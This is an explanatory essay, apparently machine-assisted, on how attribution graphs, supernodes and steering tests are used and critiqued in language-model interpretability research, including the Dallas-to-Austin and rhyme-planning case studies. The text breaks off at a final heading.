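An arrow between supernodes also depends on how signs are handled. If one member of the source supernode contributes +0.3 and another −0.3, their signed sum is zero and the arrow disappears, much as real connections disappeared from the expanded weights of InceptionV1. Summing the absolute values gives 0.6, which keeps the arrow but hides that the contributions have opposite signs.

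### What a box hides

A box doesn't show how many features it contains, and boxes of the same size can differ greatly in what they do. In the acronym diagram, "say D_" contains six features and "say _A" contains one. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of "say _A", the output barely changed, and they had to push it to −5 times its original value to see an effect. They think this is partly because the box has only one feature and partly because its influence runs through "say DA_".

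The label may also describe only part of what a feature does. One feature in the Michael Jordan box is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". The researchers deliberately include such features if they share the aspect that matters on the prompt. This works for explaining a single prompt, but a reader who took the box to be the model's representation of Jordan would be wrong about that feature. Differences that don't matter on one prompt can also matter on another. The "Digital" features respond differently to upper and lower case, so a diagram of how the model copies capitalisation might need to separate them.

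Sometimes the label is wrong. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues thought a feature represented sums that end in 5, because of what followed it in the example texts. It actually represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They caught mistakes like this because arithmetic let them plot each feature over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can plot a feature for harmful requests over every possible request. The researchers suspect that, when they study ordinary language, they combine features with different specialised roles into broad groups such as "unknown entity".

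The researchers don't measure how coherent their groups are and leave readers to judge whether the groupings make sense. In the web version, readers can hover over a box to see its features, though many probably won't. They also chose not to score the final diagrams, because these omit necessary but dull features. As one remedy, the researchers suggest comparing a family of similar prompts and setting aside the features that are active on all of them.

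Their reason for not publishing a score is partly valid, since a low score could mean that the diagram omits either unimportant details or half the mechanism. But a diagram without a score leaves the same doubt. Authors could resolve it by publishing the score with a list of the strongest features they omitted.

### The Dallas graph grouped by hand and by rule

The capital-of-Texas prompt is one of the few for which anyone has measured both what a set of supernodes omits and how much control it gives. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) used Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. The model's graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" had 1,182 features at the threshold they chose. They compared a human annotation published on Neuronpedia with their own automatic grouping.

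| Grouping | Features | Boxes | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Automatic | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

The human annotation uses under 2% of the features, and only 30% of the influence from input to output runs entirely through them. The automatic grouping uses 458 features, 22 times as many, but carries less than twice as much influence, so the annotators were good at picking important ones. The automatic grouping still misses 47% of the influence. Some of this passes through error nodes, so no grouping of features could recover it.

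These scores depend only on which features the author left out, not on how the author divided the rest into boxes. If Birardi and Paulo had put all 458 features into one box labelled "geography", the scores would still have been 0.83 and 0.53. They needed a different test to find out whether the division into boxes makes sense.

Their method, probe prompting, works as follows:

1. A language model picks out the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five similar prompts about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin".
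2. The researchers record where each feature is most active in every prompt.
3. Fixed rules give the feature a role. It may detect one word, respond to several related words, respond diffusely to a whole phrase, or promote a word that is about to appear.
4. Features with the same role and name go into one box.

A single prompt isn't enough to label a feature. Under the rules, one feature was labelled "Say (capital)" because, outside the Dallas prompt, it was active on "is", "the" and "as", always just before "capital". On the Dallas prompt alone, it was most active on "is" and could have been a feature for that verb. Because the rules are fixed, another researcher can trace why any feature was put in its supernode and change the decision.

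Birardi and Paulo adjusted the rules' thresholds on trial circuits but didn't check how much changing them would alter the supernodes. The rules also use a list of English function words, and the method produced incoherent results on a French prompt until they added French words to the list.

### Swapping one state for another

Birardi and Paulo tested the supernodes on prompts about the other 49 states. They tried to make the model answer "Austin" by suppressing the features in the original state's supernodes and amplifying those in the Texas supernodes.

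| Features amplified for Texas | States redirected to Austin |
|---|---|
| Automatic boxes | 40 of 49 |
| Human boxes | 38 of 49 |
| Features with the most influence | at most 6 of 49 |
| Random features | 0 of 49 |

The human result partly depends on the automatic method, which supplied the suppressed features in both cases because nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs by hand. The test was also lenient. The researchers could steer the features for the city, the state, the capital or any combination of them, and a swap counted as a success if at least one combination worked. With 49 trials, a difference of two states isn't evidence that either grouping is better.

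Features carrying 30% of the influence can redirect the answer from 38 states partly because the test amplifies them beyond their normal strength. The default amplification was 20 times. Where the researchers searched for a better value, successful swaps clustered around 2.4 and 6.9. A feature that contributes modestly in an ordinary run can dominate when amplified several times over.

Both prompts also ask for the capital of a state, so the features that set up this question are probably active already, and only the features specific to Texas and Austin have to be changed. The replacement score counts all the influence on the answer, including the influence of what the prompts have in common, so it can be low even when the boxes contain everything required for a swap.

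Influence alone doesn't explain the successes either. The most influential features redirected at most 6 states, even when they carried up to 2.9 times as much influence as the automatic boxes. The concepts in the boxes therefore matter, which is good evidence for the grouping. But a successful swap shows that the features can produce "Austin", and the model may not normally produce it through them. A caption for the human diagram could safely claim that the features can produce "Austin". With a replacement score of 0.30, claiming that the model normally uses them to do so would need more support.

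Birardi and Paulo repeated the experiment in three more domains: book authors, company founders and painters' first names. In three of the four domains overall, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, although they rarely produced the intended new answer. If removing a box makes the right answer less likely, that is weak evidence for its label, because many kinds of damage have this effect. Changing the answer to a specific different one is stronger evidence, because it is much less likely to happen by accident.

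With the best combination of boxes for each pair, swaps worked for 72.8% of pairs of states and 77.8% of pairs of books, compared with less than 1% for random features. The rate was 41.7% for products and 18.9% for paintings. The researchers can't say how much of the failure comes from the grouping and how much from the graphs or the transcoder, because there are no human annotations to compare against.

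Some boxes also made the swap worse. At the default strength, the swap worked for 43.6% of pairs when the state and capital boxes were steered together, but adding the city box lowered this to 31.5%. Birardi and Paulo explain that city features represent the model's input, while state and capital features represent the output it should produce. A diagram would not show this difference, since "Dallas" and "Texas" would be two similar boxes joined by an arrow.

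In a swap from Windows to Oculus, the researchers amplified the boxes they had matched to the company. The model should have answered "Palmer", the founder's name, but it produced "Rift", the name of a product. They conclude that these boxes represented the product and not the company. That is an after-the-fact guess about a single case, but the completeness and replacement scores could not have shown that the boxes might be mislabeled.

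### Letting a language model do the grouping

Annotating a graph fully by hand can take one to two researcher-hours. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, by Patel, Zhang and Hu, presents a cheaper method that relies almost entirely on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The model first describes each feature from five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches of 50, merges duplicate groups and drops irrelevant ones. The method costs 3 to 6 cents for a graph of about 80 nodes and around 60 cents for one of about 585.

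The researchers used two tests to compare the results with 15 human-annotated graphs of the same Gemma model. In feature detection, a language model gets the description of a box and ten feature descriptions, and picks the feature that belongs to the box. In text detection, it gets ten texts and picks the five that activate features in the box. Guessing would score 10% on the first test and 50% on the second.

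| Grouping | Features grouped | Boxes | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 48.5 | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, whole graph | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The automatic groups look clearly better than the human ones on feature detection, but the test favours them. GPT-5 mini formed its groups by reading feature descriptions, and the test measures whether feature descriptions match the group. Human annotators may have grouped features by their edges or their place in the graph, which the descriptions don't contain. On text detection, which uses the texts themselves, the human and automatic groups are about equal.

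The wrong options in both tests also come from features that the annotator left ungrouped. Human annotators group only a few features, so a leftover feature may fit the label just as well as the right answer. When GPT-5 mini sorts the whole graph, most of the relevant features are already grouped, so the leftovers are easier to reject. This probably accounts for some of the rise to 93.4%.

On 100 prompts about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country, the method produced a box for the intermediate step 97 times. Two of the other three graphs contained the relevant features, but GPT-5 mini hadn't grouped them, and the third had none left after pruning. Steering confirmed that the boxes affect the answer, since doubling their activity made the right capital more likely and switching them off made it less likely.

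At a few cents per graph, researchers can also search for behaviour worth studying. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* describes a trial on 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. Another language model rated the annotated graphs, and the researchers found two of interest among the ten most promising. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph contained supernodes about rivers, although the text hadn't mentioned water, and a longer continuation read "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers take this as a sign that the model was planning ahead, but they present it as a lead to follow up, which seems right because nobody has tested the grouping.

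### What a good label score leaves untested

The method did much worse on arithmetic. Earlier studies had found that language models add numbers along parallel routes, one for the last digit and another for the rough size of the sum. On about 200 addition prompts, GPT-5 mini produced 1,885 boxes. A language model sorted their labels and classified only 12 as naming an arithmetic mechanism. About 65% named something visible in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and another 29% referred to outputting a number.

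Yet boxes of this kind scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection in a sample of 20 graphs, because they were coherent groups with accurate labels. A box for plus signs did contain features about plus signs, but a reader would learn nothing from it about how the model adds.

A label score tests whether the features in a supernode resemble each other and fit its description. It doesn't test whether the supernode affects the model's output on the prompt, whether important features are missing, or whether the grouping combines steps that the model performs separately. A diagram can therefore misrepresent the mechanism even if every supernode in it scores well.

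GPT-5 mini was also unlikely to find the routes, because it was given neither the graph's edges nor each feature's layer and position. A feature for adding 6 and 9 is hard to recognise from example texts, as Ameisen and colleagues found when they mislabelled one.

### Grouping features by their connections

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups features by what activates them and how they affect the output. The pipeline is fully automatic, and the main experiments apply it to individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. For every prompt, it computes two lists of numbers for each neuron. One list records how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activity, and the other records how much the neuron contributed to each of the leading candidate answers.

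Researchers normally label a feature from the text around the point where it is active, which can miss tokens that drive it. When Arora and colleagues traced a sample of neurons back to the tokens that drove them, the preceding eight tokens explained the neurons' activity well only in the first three layers.

To compare two neurons, the method calculates how similar their input lists are (a) and how similar their output lists are (b). It replaces negative values with zero and combines the two as

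2ab / (a + b).

Two neurons with very similar inputs (a = 0.9) but different outputs (b = 0.1) get a combined similarity score of 0.18. An ordinary average would be 0.5 and might put them in the same group. If their outputs are opposed, b is zero and so is the score. The method averages the scores over all the prompts on which both neurons appear in the graph, then divides the neurons into as many groups as the researchers choose.

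Because earlier groupings were manual, Arora and colleagues had to define a good supernode. Its features should have similar functions and no opposite effects, and supernodes should be roughly even in size. On prompts about state capitals, with 64 supernodes, standard clustering methods grouped neurons with fully opposed effects in 10% to 23% of pairs. Their method, ADAG, did so in almost none, and its supernodes were much more even in size.

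ADAG's groups were not sharply separated, though. They scored 0.19 on a common measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, so many neurons were nearly as close to another group as to their own. Even when an algorithm does the grouping, the boundary between two boxes in a diagram may be partly a matter of choice.

The pipeline also writes the labels. Arora and colleagues compared its descriptions with a human expert's, using eight boxes that people had made for the Dallas prompt. They scored each description by having a language model predict the numbers in the lists from the description alone. Descriptions of what activates a box scored about equally well, with average correlations of 0.78 for the expert and 0.77 for the pipeline. The pipeline scored higher on descriptions of what a box does to the output, with 0.81 against the expert's 0.65. It had an advantage, because the comparison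 used the best of its 20 descriptions for each box.

ADAG's boxes for the Dallas prompt agree with earlier manual studies, including Anthropic's. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a box about capital cities made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Switching off a box labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most of the other boxes, including one labelled "Iowa Cedar Rapids", had little effect. The Iowa box is there because ADAG forms its boxes from prompts about many states. Boxes can therefore be compared across prompts, but an author drawing the figure for one prompt still has to decide which boxes to leave out.

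The last experiment shows that a plausible label can be far from describing a box's actual effect. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give harmful advice about taking pills, along with more than 150 variations of it. The original prompt produced harmful advice 28% of the time. Some labels fitted the results. For example, switching off a box labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate to 88%, as one would expect if the box normally steers the model towards a safe answer.

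When the researchers switched off another box, labeled "medication safety deflection", the rate of harmful answers fell to zero. The label had suggested that switching it off would make the model less safe, as had the finding that, across the variations, harmful answers were less common when the box was more active.

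## Writing the walkthrough and showing the tests

A plausible label such as "medication safety deflection" can suggest the opposite of what its box does, and only an experiment reveals the mistake. Researchers therefore usually publish attribution graphs with steering tests, in which they raise or lower the features in a box and record what the original model does. They also write a prose walkthrough, because a diagram can't show which explanations they considered or how sure they are.

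*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* established the usual form. In a typical case study, Lindsey and colleagues introduce a prompt and the ways the model might handle it, then present a supernode diagram and explain its paths one by one. They follow this with a panel of steering results and a link to the full graph.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* uses a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas as its introductory example. Claude 3.5 Haiku might reach "Austin" by first identifying the state, or it might have memorised the answer.

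In the diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "capital" leads to "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote the answer, directly and through a box labelled "say Austin". The full graph also connects "Dallas" features directly to "Austin" features, a shortcut that the model seems to use alongside the two-step route.

Each test of the diagram inhibited one box by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original activity. Inhibiting "Dallas" reduced "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" reduced "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" stopped the model from answering with capitals.

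For the second test, the researchers took a set of "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They repeated the swap with other places and sometimes had to intervene more strongly when the place wasn't a US state. They suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the circuit.

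If the model had only memorised a link between "Dallas" and "Austin", changing the state features should have made little difference. The swap is therefore good evidence that a route through the state exists. Like Birardi and Paulo's swaps, it doesn't show how much of the ordinary answer depends on that route. The diagram also doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes.

### A poem that changed the hypothesis

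The second case is how the model writes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token before the second line, where rhyme features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

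To test the location, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, trying each token position in turn. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline. They also traced the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, and suppressing "rabbit" changed the wording to suit "habit".

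In a wider test on 25 randomly chosen poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. However, one sample line they present as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare". They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have missed them in the other half, or the model may not always plan.

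The researchers report that their first guess was wrong, which shows that they didn't simply draw the graph to fit what they expected. The diagram shows only their final explanation, so a reader couldn't learn about the first guess from it.

### Which model a sentence describes

The prose can also make clear whether each claim is about the replacement model or Claude. Lindsey and colleagues write that the Dallas graph shows multi-step reasoning in the replacement model, and they treat this as a hypothesis about Claude until the steering tests support it. The arrows look the same before and after those tests, so if a walkthrough says "the model" throughout, readers can't tell which claims rest on the graph alone.

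Uncertainty is also easier to explain in text than to draw. In a case study of a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "small", an important interaction seems to work by changing where attention heads attend. The graph can't show this because it keeps attention fixed. The diagram marks the interaction with dotted lines, but readers need the text to know what they mean. The text also mentions a group of "predict size" features left out of the simpler diagrams because its effect was weaker.

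Readers who want more detail can open the interactive graph, where they can hover over or click a node to see its example texts and connections, follow a path back towards the prompt, and collect nodes into boxes. Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graph data of little use without this interface, which they call one of their main contributions. They say a trained reader can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and get the overall picture in one or two hours. But the interface takes time to learn, and the researchers warn that its short feature labels are very rough. Most readers will therefore depend on the walkthrough for anything in the graph that complicates the story.

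Besides the "say Austin" features, the Dallas graph contains one such complication, a late feature that makes "Austin" less likely where that word would otherwise be likely to come next. The researchers suspect it regulates the model's confidence. They describe it near the end of the paper, in a list of common patterns, so someone who reads only the Dallas case would not expect it.

### Order and intention

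Prose has to present events one after another, which can suggest a sequence that the graph doesn't contain. For example, the graph summarized as "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin" also has paths that skip one or both of the later boxes. Lindsey and colleagues say that almost every prompt they studied involved several mechanisms working in parallel.

Claude's attribution graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That explanation is clear and familiar, but it doesn't match the graph. Researchers can also write a convincing explanation that doesn't match the graph, so neatly ordered steps don't make a walkthrough more likely to be right.

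Some words in a walkthrough also imply intentions. Lindsey and colleagues write that Claude activates candidate words for the poem "[k]nowing that it needs to produce a line" that rhymes. The experiments show that certain features are active at the newline and affect what comes later, but not that the model knows what it needs.

A short case in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) uses similar language. A system prompt tells Claude 3.5 Haiku that it is a preschool student, and the model then says it doesn't know the square root of 27. The write-up describes the model as making a "leap" from "preschool student" to young children, then to role-playing as a child. When the researchers raised a single feature to three times its strength and asked the model its age, it replied "I'm 5 years old!" This shows that the feature can make the model answer as a child would, but the test doesn't address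 whether the model is pretending, as the term role-playing implies. The update does present its results as preliminary, like remarks at a lab meeting.

### How to read a steering panel

A steering panel usually repeats the supernode diagram with a percentage on each box, giving the box's activity as a share of its original value. To interpret the percentages, a reader needs to know how the researchers carried out the test. Ameisen and colleagues call their method constrained patching. It has four steps:

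1. Run the model on the prompt and record the MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose the features to change, a steering factor M and a range of layers.
3. In each layer of the range, replace the MLP's output with the recorded output plus (M − 1) · a · d, where a is the feature's original activation and d is what one unit of the feature writes to that layer.
4. Run the rest of the model from the end of the range, with the later MLPs working normally and attention still fixed.

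A factor of 0 switches the feature off, while a factor of −1 reverses it and changes the MLP output by twice as much. Reversal puts the model in an unusual state, because these features are never negative in an ordinary run. Ameisen and colleagues say their choice of factors is "somewhat ad-hoc", and that they often have to use negative factors to change the answer. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. When they add a feature that wasn't active on the prompt, they often have to raise it well above its usual strength.

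The method almost guarantees some of the test results. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word. The edge from A to B comes from fixed weights and a fixed attention pattern, and the patch changes A's output directly, so inhibiting A will lower B whether or not the rest of the graph is right. Only the effects on C and the word test the later steps in the graph.

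In the Dallas panel, the fall in "Texas" after inhibiting "Dallas" is therefore weak evidence. The fall in "say Austin" is better, although some of it could come from the direct connections between "Dallas" and "Austin". The change in the model's answer is the strongest evidence. Lindsey and colleagues also regard effects on the output as the most important check, because they are easy to interpret and don't have this problem.

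The choice of layers to patch also affects the results. In the acronym example from *Circuit Tracing*, the features for "Analytics" act mostly through other features in layer 13 and later. If the patch covers those layers, it overwrites the later effects the test is meant to reveal. *Circuit Tracing* tries different end layers for each box and reports the one that suppresses the answer most. Some choice is unavoidable because no single end layer captures a feature's whole effect. But the largest of several measurements usually overstates the typical effect, so authors should show the others as well.

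Iterative patching instead recalculates the features inside the range, so it includes the later effects. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing edges, because repeatedly converting activations into features and back can cause cascading errors.

A result that fits the explanation perfectly can be partly luck. On 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues report both results and advise taking "such numerology" with a grain of salt. If they had shown only the first, readers would have trusted the explanation too much.

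Readers also need to know the strength of the intervention and the probability of the new answer. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that the poem study gives no numerical steering strength. He repeated its position test with seven combinations of small open models and transcoders, and the best strength ranged from 1 to 25. In one combination, injecting a different feature raised the best effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline probability. The baseline was so low that the injected word's probability was still only 0.9%, so a panel that gave only the ratio would make a negligible effect look large.

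### How well graphs predict the effects of changes

Each panel covers a few boxes on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph, measured the effect on later features, and compared these effects with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.72. It compares only rankings, and would be 1 if the graph ranked the pairs in exactly the right order.

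A correlation of 0.72 means that a pair of features with a strong connection in the graph usually has a strong effect in the model. The comparison ignored signs, so a graph could show inhibition where the model has excitation and still score well. The patches covered each feature's own layer and the next two, so the method probably guarantees some of the agreement for nearby pairs.

In another test, the researchers made the same change to the original model and to the local replacement model, then compared the resulting changes in later layers. One layer on, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. Cosine similarity is 1 if two changes point in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The direction of the changes became less accurate gradually, but their size could become very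 inaccurate, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local replacement model keeps its normalisation factors fixed.

These results are a problem for walkthroughs because only the later effects of an intervention really test a graph, and the replacement model predicts those effects worst. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the decay seems at odds with the success of their case studies, and conclude that their descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level. The tests in the case studies are also coarse, since they usually involve changing whole supernodes and checking whether others go up or down. A walkthrough's claim that "Texas" promotes "Austin" can therefore be made with some confidence, but a claim about how much would require much more evidence.

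### Success cases as existence proofs

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of prompts, and drew their case studies from those prompts. They call these cases a biased sample and say that even the successful ones capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" presents its case studies as existence proofs, meaning concrete evidence that a mechanism operates in some context. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of selection, because one sound example is enough to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can use an intermediate step, no matter how many other prompts produced unreadable graphs.

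The example still has to be sound, and choosing examples for their satisfying graphs can make that less likely, because some graphs look neat by chance. To guard against this, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and boxes before measuring the steering results, and they tried to run the validation experiments only after choosing a case. The steering results are therefore better evidence than the neatness of the diagram.

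An existence proof also can't show how common a mechanism is. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* says in its introduction that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" uses several reasoning steps internally. That may well be true, but to support a claim about frequency, the researchers would need to count how often this happens across prompts that weren't selected for producing clear graphs.

Success cases also cannot show that something is absent. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problem in a model with their method would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe, because they could easily have missed one.

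### Looking for the rhyme plan in other models

The poem study has attracted the most follow-up work, partly because it makes a precise claim about where the plan is. Jacopin's models had 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In his first tests, he ended the prompt just before the rhyming word. Steering worked at only one position in each combination, either the last token of the prompt or the one before it, and never at the newline.

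A model that is about to produce the rhyme has nothing left to plan, so Jacopin also had the models write the whole line. With one Gemma model, steering at the newline made the injected word the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end didn't change. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "Around" was the injected word.

His features might have been the wrong ones. He selected them by the words they promote, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a finished line. So in a final test on the Gemma model, he replaced the model's entire state at the newline, rather than individual features, with its state from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that could easily be chance.

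Jacopin calls this a boundary condition rather than a refutation, because his models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. But size may not be the whole explanation. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering the rhyme at the newline works in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. In Gemma, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is also active on the newline after the first line of a couplet, where a plan would be useful, but not on the newline after the second. The equivalent Llama feature isn't active on newlines.

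Part of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes two claims about a position in the text. The weaker claim is that researchers can read the coming rhyme better from the model's state there than from its state elsewhere. The stronger claim is that swapping in the state from a run that targets another rhyme redirects the output. A label based on a feature's example texts can't establish the stronger claim.

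*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard for planning. A model's representation of a future word must cause it both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that leads up to the word (backward planning). For example, a model that represents "accountant" as a future word should write "an" before it. But a model that represents "Austin" after "The capital of Texas" isn't planning backward when it writes "is", because it would have written "is" anyway.

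Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on couplets. When they steered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so these models plan forward. They then checked whether the words leading up to the rhyme had adapted to it. Under the same steering, the models were no more likely to produce the new rhyme after the new wording than after the original. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models do little backward planning in these couplets.

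By this standard, the poem study has evidence for both kinds of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, since suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words before the rhyme. But the detailed evidence comes from one poem, and the follow-up studies show that other models can rhyme without the same mechanism. It is therefore much safer to conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned this rhyme than that language models in general plan their rhymes.

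### From an effect to an explanation

Other critics question how much any steering result can establish. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. In their example from neuroscience, temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect comes partly from disturbing other circuits. Language models can likewise compensate for a missing component, as they do with the backup heads in the indirect object circuit.

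Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what a component is supposed to do, which other quantities should change when researchers disturb it, and which should stay the same. The Dallas panel partly follows this advice by showing "say a capital" holding steady while "Texas" falls. A panel that showed only a drop in the right answer would fit almost any explanation.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists common ways in which papers claim more than their evidence supports, such as describing "the" circuit without testing alternatives or drawing a general conclusion from one kind of input. Four language models rated up to 186 claims from interpretability papers, and each judged between 34% and 51% of them to be stronger than the methods could support. These percentages are rough because the models agreed with one another only moderately. On papers about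 finding circuits, their agreement was 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Even a correct attribution graph describes only a single run of the model. The joint replication introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describes these graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. To find that out, researchers have to compare many related prompts.

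The replacement model may also compute the answer differently from the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a tiny network whose weights were set by hand, so its method is known. The first layer checks whether a and b differ and whether c and d differ, and the second layer combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the network perfectly without using any second-layer features, so its circuit goes from the inputs to the answer in one step. Removing the second-layer neuron makes the original network fail, which shows that the network needs both steps.

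The usual training penalty encourages this shortcut. A feature that writes equally strongly to four layers has a combined size only twice that of a feature that writes to one, so writing to extra layers adds relatively little to the penalty. On a LessWrong post about the same work, a commenter objected that such differences matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs. One of the authors replied that two methods of multiplication can always give the same answers and still be different methods. The reply matters more than the objection for a walkthrough, which is meant to describe the steps.

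Cross-layer transcoders tend to hide intermediate steps, which makes the shortcut in the Dallas case more doubtful than the step through Texas. This bias could turn part of the route through Texas into a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", but it doesn't explain why "Texas" appears in the graph. A graph from a per-layer transcoder would help show whether the shortcut is real.

### What a walkthrough should state

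To let readers judge a case study, the authors should state:

- how they chose the prompt, how many others they tried, and how many of those gave a usable graph;
- which explanations they considered, including their own first guess, and which result counts against each;
- whether each claim is about the replacement model or the original;
- the strength and layers of every intervention, how they chose them, and what happened at other settings;
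- which effects the method nearly guarantees and which could have turned out differently;
- the probability of the answer before and after steering, with the result of steering random features for comparison;
- what experiment would show that a word such as "planning" is wrong;
- which paths in the full graph the prose leaves out, and which other prompts and models they tested.

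## Choosing a format for the mechanism and the reader

The formats are easiest to compare when they describe the same behaviour, as in two studies of GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model usually continues with a two-digit number above 32. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) drew a schematic of how it does this. The interpretability company Goodfire traced the same behaviour with an attribution graph in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025).

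### One behaviour in two formats

Hanna and colleagues scored GPT-2 small by adding the probabilities of all years after the start year and subtracting the probabilities of the rest. The score can range from −100% to 100%, and the model averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences.

The researchers used path patching to find the circuit, with altered sentences in which the start year ended in 01. When the original year ends in 32, a component that normally favours years after 32 instead favours years after 01, which pushes the model towards answers that are too early. They found seven attention heads and four MLPs (MLPs 8 to 11). In the schematic, the heads attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence, where MLPs 9, 10 and 11 raise the scores of later years. MLP 8 affects the output mainly through the other three MLPs.

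In the main test, Hanna and colleagues fed the original sentences only through the paths in the schematic and gave the rest of the model the altered ones. The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When they did the reverse, the score fell to −36.6%, so the model gave more probability to wrong years than to right ones.

Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and made a graph for one prompt about a war that began in 1711. It picked the features at the last token that contributed most to the ten leading answers, then ran about 100 prompts with other start years to see how those features behaved. It didn't group the features into supernodes. Readers get the pruned graph, and heat maps and example texts for nine hand-picked features.

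These features show details that the schematic's MLP boxes leave out. One is active only when the start year is 11, and it promotes numbers close to 11. Another is active for start years from 6 to 14 and promotes answers from about 10 to 30. A third promotes even numbers after an odd start year, and in ordinary text it responds to the "and" in "pros and cons". One fairly influential feature promotes small numbers, which works against the task.

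The schematic is better at showing how the start year reaches the end of the sentence, because it names the heads that move it. Goodfire's graph connects the start year to the last token but doesn't show why the heads attend to the start year. The schematic also covers every start year in the data, and Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit beyond that data. It recovered 88.9% of the model's performance on sentences about price ranges, but only 67.8% on a rising list of years. Adding one more MLP and two more heads raised the second figure.

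They also found sentences on which the circuit runs when it shouldn't. If a war "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", where YY stands for any two digits, the answer should be an earlier year, but GPT-2 small uses the same circuit and predicts a later one. A graph of the 1711 prompt can't show this. Goodfire also reports no steering or ablation tests, so the roles it gives to its features have less support than those in the schematic.

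### Where the two accounts disagree

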